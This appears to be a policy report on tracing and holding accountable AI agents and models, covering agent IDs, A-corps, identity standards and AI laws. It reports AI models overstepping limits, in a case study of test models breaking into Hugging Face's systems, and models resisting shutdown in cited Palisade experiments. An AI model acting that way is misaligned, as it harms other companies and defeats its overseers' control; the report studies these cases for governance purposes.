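Signals on real networks travel slower than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. Smuggling, a slow connection or a switched-off machine could each cause a late or missing answer. The method also relies on the chip's signing key staying secret.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for export-controlled chips. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had built software, optional for customers, that could show which country a chip was in. A voluntary check can help an honest data centre prove that it still has its chips, but a smuggler will not install the software. Some buyers resist compulsory checks because they fear that the same mechanism could be used to spy on them or switch off their machines.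 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over such fears in July 2025, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contained any tracking or remote shut-off features.

For attribution, a location check would mostly help identify a machine's owner. If an investigator already knew that a chip had run a harmful agent, its location could identify the data centre, and the data centre's rental records could identify the customer. But the check would not show which weights the chip is running, and the same chip might serve Llama to one customer in the morning and a stolen model to another in the afternoon.

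Almost none of these records cover personal computers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a gaming PC has no account with a model vendor and rents nothing from a cloud company. They may have bought the graphics card second-hand, and the proposed location checks are for data-centre chips. If their agent breaks into someone else's system directly from their home connection, the internet provider can still link the IP address to a household, but its records would not show that a model was involved.

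## Identifying agent instances and who answers for them

Companies keep account, cloud and payment records mainly to bill customers, and an investigator has to piece them together after something has gone wrong. An agent ID would exist before anything went wrong. The agent would show it to each service it used, and the service could cite it later if the agent caused trouble. Chan and colleagues proposed such IDs in 2024, with a separate one for each instance.

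### What an ID contains and how a service checks it

The ID has an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes, which are any other facts that might help someone dealing with that instance. Chan and colleagues suggest writing the identifier as a system number followed by an instance number. Anyone handling a complaint could then tell which system and which running copy were involved.

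Chan and colleagues would start with three attributes for each instance: the system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The links between instances matter most for attribution. In one of their examples, a user's agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different vendors, and each one makes scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mostly save time.

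The company that runs the model for the user would issue the identifiers, because it can see when a new session starts. It would create a new identifier for each new chat and, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest, keep the old one when a user reloads a saved session. If a user regenerates a reply and continues with both versions, each version would get its own identifier, linked to the conversation they branched from. Users could break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. To catch that, the company would have to compare its users' conversations, which Chan and colleagues think may be justified only where the stakes are high.

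A dishonest party could alter an ID on its way to the service, forge one in a vendor's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary encrypted web connections prevent alteration. A digital signature prevents forgery, provided a trusted third party has confirmed whose key it is, as certificate authorities do for websites. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID, the vendor has to tie it to a particular message. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to photos and other media, in which the signature also covers the content. With a similar signature, an ID copied from one message would fail the check on any other.

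None of these checks ensures that the attributes are accurate. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. A valid ID that linked to that card could still have given a shop outdated information.

### One purchase by an agent

Suppose someone asks a hosted assistant to buy a kettle. The vendor has already given the session an ID. When the assistant places the order, the vendor attaches the ID to the order and signs both together. The shop's software checks the signature, finds no worrying incidents, accepts the order and stores the ID with it. Two weeks later, the owner of the payment card complains that they never bought a kettle.

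| | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The order, the delivery address, the payment details, the vendor's name and the ID | The user's account with the vendor, or what the user asked for |
| Vendor (the issuer) | The account, the order and any part of the conversation it has kept | Whether the cardholder agreed to the purchase |
| Investigator | The shop's records at first, then the vendor's records for that one session, probably after a legal order | Who was really using the account, if someone had stolen or shared it |

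The ID lets the investigator ask the vendor about one session. Without it, they might have to ask about every order the vendor's agents placed around that time. But identifying the person behind the session still relies on the account records, so if the account is in a stolen name, the ID will lead the investigator to the wrong person.

### Why anyone would adopt one

The shop and the investigator gain most from the ID, while the vendor has to build the system and the user gives up some privacy. Chan and colleagues therefore expect outside pressure to drive adoption. A government could require IDs for large financial transactions, where it already requires identity checks on people. Services could limit how many requests an agent may make without an ID. They could also give users a reason to want an ID by letting agents that have one skip CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep bots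 out.

Their precedent is HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol. No central authority forced websites to adopt it, but it gradually became normal after browsers began warning visitors about sites that hadn't. The example is encouraging but not close, because most websites want visitors to know who owns them, while many people who send out agents would prefer not to be traceable.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials of agent IDs, in areas such as payments and contacting people, and would still let agents without IDs use the services.

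### Agents that copy, split and merge

Any ID scheme has to define what counts as one agent. Chan and colleagues do this by convention, with roughly one ID per chat session. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually need something more durable, which is why they distinguish between thin and thick identification.

Thin identification links each action to a human. Thick identification sorts AI systems into separate agents with stable goals, so that a court could penalise the agent itself when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare this with an employee who commits murder at work. The law would be perverse if it could punish only the employer, who may have had no way of knowing.

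Thin identification doesn't require counting the agents. In a hypothetical household network, seventeen copies of Claude could be treated as one agent or seventeen, as long as every copy can be traced to the same household. The count matters a great deal for thick identification, because a penalty has to affect whatever is pursuing the goal. If all the copies are pursuing the same outcome, shutting one down achieves little because the others will continue. If each copy's goal is to be the one that completes the task, the copies are rivals, and penalising one may not deter the rest.

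Agents are hard to count when they combine. If agents built on models from several companies work together on one task, counting by model gives several agents and counting by goal gives one. An agent can also persist after its operator has updated its weights, rewritten its instructions and started new conversations. Other agents exist for a single step and leave nothing to examine. Behaviour doesn't reliably identify an instance either, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

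There is a little experimental evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Researchers told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Models that already resisted being shut down then resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That may be right, but changing the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour for many other reasons, so the tests don't show where one agent ends and another begins.

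### A company run by AI agents

They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. This avoids the counting. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves, and a national registry would record them along with the A-corp's public keys.

Under this scheme, the kettle's buyer would be an A-corp. The AI system managing the A-corp holds a master key, which it uses to issue narrower permissions called tokens. In Arbel and colleagues' example, one token lets an agent view network settings but not change them, and another lets an agent authorise purchases up to $100. If the shopping agent has the second kind, the shop checks the token against the registry, and an order above the limit fails, as a card payment over its limit would. An investigator can later trace the token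 to the master key, the A-corp and its human owner, without having to decide whether the agent that ordered the kettle is the same one that asks for a refund.

The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, even if a sub-agent exceeded its instructions in doing it.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from the A-corp's need for money. The AI systems running an A-corp need its assets to pay for computing, and the A-corp would lose assets if it caused harm. The systems would therefore have a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would run out of money and disappear, and those that remained would behave like single agents with consistent goals.

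The thin half of this proposal looks practical because it combines existing tools such as signatures, limited tokens and company registers. The thick half is a prediction about how AI systems will respond to incentives, and the article includes no experiment to support it. The prediction is most plausible for an agent that runs for years and builds up savings, and less plausible for a sub-agent that exists for one network scan and has nothing to lose.

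Owners could also try to avoid responsibility by setting up a separate A-corp with almost no money for every agent. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital requirements would make this costly, and that courts can already hold owners liable when their company has too little capital. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, by contrast, argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues' answer depends on compulsory disclosure of owners, so an A-corp law without that requirement would be hard to defend.

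A-corps remain a proposal. The nearest existing laws are in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise organisations that their members govern partly through software.

### What companies use now and what is still on paper

Companies already give identities to running programs, and some are extending the practice to agents. The main system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). The US standards agency, NIST, has begun work on agents specifically, and individuals have submitted designs to the IETF, including Hood's *AGTP Identifier Chain* (2026).

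| Scheme | Status | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Open standard, deployed inside companies | A running program or service |
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF standard since 2012, very widely deployed | What a program may do on someone's behalf |
| NIST's agent identity project | Concept paper from February 2026, with no requirements | Not yet settled |
| AGTP identifier chain | Individual draft, not an IETF standard | An agent, its owner and each of its actions |
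| Instance IDs | Research proposal | Roughly one chat session |
| A-corps | Legal proposal | A legal entity and its owners |

SPIFFE replaces long-lived passwords and keys with short-lived certificates. SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, a guide from a company that sells identity software, describes the process. A program requests an identity from a helper on the same machine. The helper uses information from the platform to check what the program is, then issues it a certificate that is often valid for only minutes or hours. Two programs can then check each other's certificates before exchanging data.

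A SPIFFE certificate may identify a service rather than an agent instance. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* describes a demonstration in which long-running services hold the certificates, and separate signed tokens name the user and the agent that a service is acting for. Many agents could share one service, so an investigator would also need the tokens. HashiCorp, which sells security software, instead describes giving every agent in a group its own SPIFFE identity.

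Even then, the certificate may belong to a program other than the agent. NHIMG, an industry group focused on software identities, points out that companies often place a small helper program in front of an application to handle its connections. The other side then authenticates the helper, which doesn't prove which agent made the request. NHIMG also stresses that SPIFFE only issues identities, so companies need other software to decide what each program may do.

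SPIFFE suits a company that wants to know which of its own programs did something. It is less useful to a shop dealing with a stranger's agent, because the shop would first have to trust the stranger's certificates, which need not identify a legally responsible person. Still, support for using SPIFFE with agents is growing. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists work on SPIFFE by HPE, a computer maker, among the members' contributions to agent security.

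NIST already publishes standards for digital signatures and for checking people's identities online, and Arbel and colleagues cite both as foundations for A-corps. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, a non-binding project plan, asked for comments on how organisations could identify AI agents and control what they may do, using existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE where possible.

Hood's draft goes much further and would have every request carry an Agent-ID, identifying what acted, and an Owner-ID, identifying who is responsible. The Agent-ID is a hash of a signed document that the agent receives at setup and that names its owner. If the agent gets a new owner, it needs a new document and so a new Agent-ID. A service following the draft would refuse any request without an Owner-ID.

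Each signed record of an action would contain the hash of the agent's previous record, so nobody could delete or rewrite one in the middle without being detected. For a purchase, the record would also include the shop's identity. This would give the investigator of the kettle order a much better trail than most shops keep today. However, the Agent-ID stays the same for the agent's whole life, so it is less specific than an instance ID, and the session number that would narrow it down is optional. Services would also need to adopt a new protocol. Hood published this version in May 2026, with an expiry date of 22 November.

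### The Hugging Face intrusion as an attribution problem

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful test for all these schemes because the company knew that an agent was responsible but not whose it was. The activity lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. It didn't know whether the agents ran on a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or on an open-weight model, so it couldn't tell whether any vendor would have logs. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

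OpenAI got in touch that same day to ask whether the intrusion had affected it, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. So the two companies were discussing the intrusion four days before either realised that OpenAI's own models had caused it.

On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems, and on 20 July its investigators connected this with Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Willison explains that they made the connection after OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because they were involved in the intrusion.

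On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models that it had been testing internally, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, dates the intrusion to 11 July, roughly ten days earlier.

The companies solved the case because the same credentials turned up in both sets of records. An ID is designed to provide this kind of match. If its logs had contained identifiers signed by OpenAI, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about them by 16 July and might have had an answer within minutes. That would have saved at least four days, and perhaps a week if Hugging Face had asked on the 13th. The police would also have learned early on that they were probably not looking for a criminal gang.

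But the logs would have contained IDs only if the agents had sent them, which is unlikely. OpenAI was running a test that was not supposed to reach other companies' systems, so it had little reason to attach IDs for those companies to read. A Hugging Face rule requiring IDs wouldn't have helped much, since an intruder avoids the checks that ordinary visitors go through. In July 2026, a missing ID would have been no more suspicious than a missing signature or attestation.

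IDs could have been more useful inside OpenAI. Hugging Face described thousands of actions spread across many short-lived environments. If OpenAI had given every test instance an ID and recorded it with the instance's network activity, its staff could have identified the runs involved more quickly, regardless of what the agents showed to outsiders. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to notice the problem and look.

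OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so once it had recognised its models, there was no chain of customers and resellers to follow. No person seems to have asked for the intrusion. The case was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

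### When the key is copied with the agent

Anyone who copies an agent's software may also copy its key, and both copies can then sign as the same agent. The damage depends on who holds the key. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the vendor can keep the key and sign on the agent's behalf, so someone who copies the whole conversation still can't produce a valid ID.

A-corps are much more exposed, because the AI system in charge holds the master key. Arbel and colleagues would bind the A-corp to anything signed with that key, and they accept that an AI manager who gives broad powers to the wrong system would have no legal remedy. They see this as a good reason for managers to be careful. The rule is harsh on the human owner, who could lose everything in the A-corp to a theft they had no practical way to prevent.

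Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. In Red Hat's demonstration, certificates last one hour, so a copied key would be useless after that, and a copy of the program running elsewhere shouldn't be able to get a new certificate from the company's system. But an agent can send thousands of requests within an hour. HashiCorp also mentions revoking credentials, but someone has to notice the theft first. Tokens with narrow permissions limit what a thief can do. A thief with a token for purchases up to $100 can't buy anything more expensive, but could make many small purchases unless the token also limits the total.

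A user can also lend an ID willingly. Chan and colleagues hope people will hesitate to do this because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation, but they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors. A valid ID would show whose agent bought something, but not who ended up with it.

### Agents that carry no ID

People who plan to do harm will run agents without IDs, or use a vendor that doesn't issue them. The usual reply is that services can restrict such agents. A bank might refuse large transfers, and a telephone company might refuse to connect calls. This only works if the service can tell agents from humans, since humans don't carry these IDs and an agent can pretend to be human. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for an ID from anyone who fails a CAPTCHA, but they admit that software is getting better at passing these tests.

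Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false credentials, which unsophisticated victims won't detect. Some buyers and sellers want anonymity because their trade is illegal, and others would prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials for economically significant actions and require businesses to check them, with penalties for both. They also suggest a lighter version limited to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

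A mandate could work quite well for purchases like the kettle, because the agent needs a shop and a payment provider, and the law can put duties on both. It would do far less to prevent intrusions, since a hacker's agent doesn't need the victim's consent.

Someone would also have to issue IDs to people who run open-weight models on their own computers. If nobody did, an ID mandate would push them towards the big vendors. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues website certificates automatically. That would keep honest users from being locked out. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who they are, so IDs from an equally automatic service for agents would be weak evidence of who was responsible.

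### IDs as a means of surveillance

An ID that helps an investigator follow an agent from one service to another would also help advertisers and governments follow it. Chan and colleagues compare such IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. Even if an ID contains no name, the timing and details of an agent's activities may reveal whose it is. The vendor may also keep a database linking IDs to accounts, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. A record of the errands an agent runs for someone over months would reveal far more about them than most browsing histories.

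Agent IDs could cause harm beyond loss of privacy. Businesses might rank users by their agents' records and turn some away unfairly. Political campaigns could try to influence particular people through their assistants. If most agents dealt only with agents that had IDs, people who objected to the system would have little choice but to join it.

One reply is to show each party only what it needs. Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows who the customer is, unless a legal order requires more. This seems the right model for a small purchase, such as a kettle, but it fits awkwardly with their broader proposal to publicly tie AI actions to known humans. If anyone can look up an A-corp's owner in the registry, the shop can too. To provide the privacy of a credit card, the registry would have to hide owners'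 names from the public but let investigators see them.

Using a new identifier for each session makes it harder for shops to combine their records, though the links between related instances partly undo this. Hood's draft gives up that protection by sending a permanent Agent-ID and Owner-ID with every request. Permanent IDs would make it easier to investigate an incident, but also to build a profile of the owner. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure, so buying a kettle would not require it.

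## What accountability laws require and what they would need

Almost every technique for tracing a model or an agent works better if people have a legal duty to use it. So far, the main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States impose few such duties. They mainly regulate the company that develops a model, and require it to provide documents, security measures and incident reports. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to publish a hash of its model's weights or give each running instance an ID.

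| Law | Status in December 2026 | Weights | Running instance | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers document their models and must secure the most capable ones | Not covered | The developer, and anyone who modifies the model on a very large scale |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Most apply from December 2027 | Covered only as part of a system | The system must be able to log events | The system's provider and the organisation using it |
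| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | Not covered | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | Not covered | The developer |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not passed | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful systems | Covered only where the developer controls it | The developer |

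### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Every provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Gemini, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The documentation describes details such as the model's architecture and size but doesn't have to include a hash.

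The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these providers to report serious incidents without undue delay and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

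A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply, and it comes closer than the Act to tracking copies. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep an internal registry of the devices and places where they store unreleased weights. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. But outsiders can't search the registry, and it doesn't cover weights the developer has released.

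The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signing gives a company less legal protection than following an official standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that only official standards create a presumption that a company has complied, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

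The Act comes closest to requiring a record of what an instance did in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, whose logs must include when each use began and ended and who checked the result. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), an organisation using any high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the provider immediately about a serious incident.

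These logging rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they won't require logs to contain a session ID or a hash of the weights. General coding agents and agents that break into other companies' servers would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

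### Who answers for a modified model in Europe

A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's AI system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

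Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this, so most derivatives on Hugging Face have no new legal provider.

The test is easy to apply, but it measures the computing used to modify a model rather than the danger of the result. Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training, which can take far less than a third of the original computing. He also cites Kontosis, who argues that the Act places duties on the original developer but largely fails to settle who is responsible for harm after deployment.

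### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the kill switch bill

California's SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

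The theft of model weights meets the definition of an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company could therefore discover that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model and have no duty under this part of the law to tell California if nobody had yet been hurt. By the time the harm occurred, the logs that might have identified the thief could be gone.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The final version largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires anyone to track released weights or identify the operator of an instance.

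The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could intervene during a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action its developer didn't intend. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Four months later, Lieu was still trying to get it passed before the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

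Its sponsors cited OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face as an example of the danger, but it isn't clear that OpenAI would have had to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the events that developers would have to report, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction and a loss of control. These events count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion began in a structured test and ended on another company's servers. If the exemption depends on where the model was supposed to be working, OpenAI would not have had to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why it doesn't clearly cover the case.

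### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Regulators could require more than these laws do. In his September 2026 review, Ansari assesses twenty mechanisms for governing models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. He searched the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as it stood on 22 May 2026 and rated how close each mechanism was to being put into use.

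| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial basis already in use | 15 | Tracing requests to accounts, limiting request rates, suspending access |
| About two to three years away | 2 | Attested inference, classifying what kind of work a model is doing |
| About five to ten years away | 2 | Cryptographic proofs of inference, a hardware certificate for each reply |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

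The fifteen mechanisms are less ready than they sound, because a mechanism qualifies if a major vendor already sells something it could build on, even if a regulator couldn't rely on that product. For example, reports of a model's test results count as ready because vendors let customers run tests, but no vendor in the review signs the results cryptographically. One of the products Ansari cites, OpenAI's Evals platform, was due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

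He then rated every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer (who runs the model), the user and the fine-tuner. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. Against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, three give partial protection and the other seventeen are inadequate.

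The totals of Ansari's published ratings give a better overall picture than the figure of fifteen. Of the 240 combinations of mechanism and adversary, 86 don't apply. Ansari rates 38 of the other 154 as adequate, or about a quarter.

Some of these ratings are debatable. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit against the state because he assumes the state would still need a commercial platform to operate at scale, but a government with its own data centres might not. He also rates test reports as adequate against fine-tuners at every level of capability, then concedes that a capable fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model.

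A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure gives partial credit for ratings that are close, and without that credit kappa is 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating moves the higher figure by about 0.13.

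Nobody else checked the adversary ratings, so the finding about states is one author's judgement. It is still convincing, because a state that has the weights and the hardware doesn't need any of the four vendors. The evidence about the vendors is weaker, because Ansari confirmed each feature by searching the documentation for keywords and didn't read the sources in full (Amazon's user guide alone has about 4,800 pages). Keyword searching is a reasonable way to find out whether a feature exists, but it provides little evidence of how well the feature works.

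### Reference hashes, modifiers and attestation

A public register of reference hashes would let an investigator who found a model on a server look up who had released it. Several published designs include part of such a register. Schnabl and colleagues put the hashes of tested models in a public log, and Sharif's draft has developers sign a record of their weights. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for AI agents, want each agent's registered profile to list the models it uses and the tests run on them.

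Hashing takes little compute, and a hash doesn't reveal the weights, so even developers of secret models could register a hash. The main objection is that a register would identify only exact copies, including unaltered stolen ones, and would miss nearly every derivative.

Duties on people who modify models would help fill that gap. A law could require fine-tuners to record the parent model's hash and register the new one. Williams and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, consider these downstream developers an essential part of the chain, but they think voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer should come before direct regulation. Their caution makes sense because many small companies and hobbyists would have to do the paperwork.

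O'Keefe and Frazier suggest limiting the burden by bringing a rule into force only once software can handle most of the compliance cheaply. Recording a parent model's hash looks like a good candidate, since a fine-tuning program could do it automatically. Enforcement would still be a problem, because someone who uploads a harmful derivative from an anonymous account can ignore the duty. Investigators would then have to rely on fingerprints, which can wrongly match unrelated models.

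A law could also require attestation for particular uses, such as running critical infrastructure. Ansari thinks vendors could comply by adapting hardware they already have, and the measured overhead for small models is low. But a dishonest operator who physically possesses the server may be able to forge the evidence, so the law would have to specify where the machines are kept and who guards them.

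### Unidentified agents, logs and investigators

Hadfield and colleagues propose that agents show more identification for riskier actions. A shop might ignore an agent's identity for a small order, but a bank, a company renting out AI chips or a laboratory that synthesises biological materials could demand proof of who is behind it. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start without new legislation, whereas Arbel and colleagues want identification to be compulsory.

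The burden falls partly on people who have nothing to do with agents, because they may have to keep proving that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues also raise the main objection, that strict rules could push agents into less regulated markets, especially cryptocurrency. They suggest that developers train agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it. That would restrain ordinary commercial agents, but someone with the weights could undo that training.

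Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can choose to have no logs kept. Google's standard period is 90 days, but 60 for some of the most capable models it hosts, including Claude Mythos. In Arbel and colleagues' story, the FBI arrives three months after the agents did their work. OpenAI's logs would have expired about two months earlier, and Google's would be at or past their limit.

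The EU's six-month minimum would be long enough in that case, if the agent counted as a high-risk system. A longer period for all models would cost more and put more private conversations at risk. The Act lets data-protection law override the six months. A rule could reduce the privacy risk by keeping account names, times and model versions longer than the conversations, but investigators often couldn't tell whether a user had asked for the harm.

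Investigators need a lawful way to obtain these records. Hadfield and colleagues propose that a neutral third party hold the identity of each agent's owner and disclose it only through due process of law after the agent has caused harm. This would stop shops from looking up owners out of curiosity, but the third party would become an attractive target for attackers.

Ansari, drawing on Chatzipanagiotis, describes another approach from aviation, where independent bodies investigate accidents and keep incident reports separate from decisions about liability. Companies are more willing to report mistakes when the report won't be used against them. Doing the same for AI would require a new agency, and the technical staff it needs are scarce. Victims could reasonably object that they need the same evidence to win compensation, so the protection should probably cover the company's report but not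 the underlying logs.

Investigators may also need models that will examine an attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial models refused to analyse the logs from the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI later admitted the company to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. It is better for a victim to have such access before an attack.

### Revocation and recognition between countries

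Vendors can already throttle, suspend or close an account, which Ansari lists as one of the fifteen mechanisms with a commercial basis. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply the same idea to whole models. Hadfield and colleagues also want procedures for freezing the financial accounts of agents that are out of control.

Revocation is more disruptive when its target is less precise. Suspending one instance affects one customer, but shutting down a popular model stops the work of everyone who uses it, possibly including hospitals. A government would be reluctant to order that, so a shutdown power would be much more useful if vendors could also identify the harmful instance. The main objection is that neither kind of order works on weights that someone has downloaded or stolen.

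Agents and models also cross borders easily. Ansari describes how one request can start in one country, go to a vendor based in another, and run in a third country's data centre on chips from a fourth country's manufacturer. If these countries don't recognise each other's checks, each has to repeat them or rely on evidence it can't verify. He sees shared certification bodies as the main advantage of an international agreement. He also considers attested inference, signed tool calls and test reports more useful under such an agreement than under one country's law.

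His closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and whose members evaluate each other's compliance. More than 200 jurisdictions have implemented the rules, which is encouraging, but this took about thirty years. Shared certification would also require governments to trust each other's institutions, and the September 2026 accusations about distillation suggest that the United States and China are far from doing so. An agreement among allies would be easier, but it would leave out the countries where a state-backed thief is most likely to be.

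### Three approaches and three cases

Most of these proposals take one of three approaches. A government can regulate developers, as the EU, California and New York mainly do. It can regulate the cloud companies and platforms that run models, as Egan, Heim and their colleagues have proposed. Or it can write liability rules that don't require the victim to trace every technical step.

| | Cooperative company | Fine-tuner of open weights | Thief abroad |
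|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating developers | Works well: the company secures its weights, reports incidents and can suspend a model | Mostly misses: small changes create no new provider in the EU | Places duties on the victim of the theft, not the thief |
| Regulating clouds and platforms | Works well: records show who rented what, and the platform can cut off access | Works if the fine-tuner rents servers or uses a platform, but not on a home computer | Works only if the thief uses a company within the law's reach |
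| Liability without full technical proof | Works well: the company has assets and keeps records | Works if someone can identify the fine-tuner, who may have little money | The thief may be liable, but a court can rarely collect |

All three work for the cooperative company, so the choice between them depends on the other two cases. Developer rules do least for the fine-tuner, because the original developer can't control weights it has released. Cloud rules do more. Ansari judges ten of his twenty mechanisms to be central tools for platforms, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for voluntary self-regulation, because a platform handles every request and can act on it directly. None of the ten works on a model that runs entirely on its owner's machine.

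Theft of a model's weights by someone abroad is the hardest case. Rules for developers help most before the theft, by making it less likely. Afterwards, a quick report could warn cloud companies to look for the stolen weights, which is a good argument for California to stop requiring that someone be hurt before a theft must be reported. Rules for cloud companies could then keep the thief out of the biggest and most convenient data centres, though this would hardly affect a state that has its own.

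### Liability when nobody can trace the instance

Liability rules can spare victims from having to prove some of the facts that investigators struggle to establish. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose work Arbel and colleagues cite, argues for making developers strictly liable for some of the harm their systems cause, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A victim would need to show whose model did the damage but not which instance did it. Such a rule would make developers of open-weight models pay for the actions of strangers they can't monitor, and some would probably stop releasing weights.

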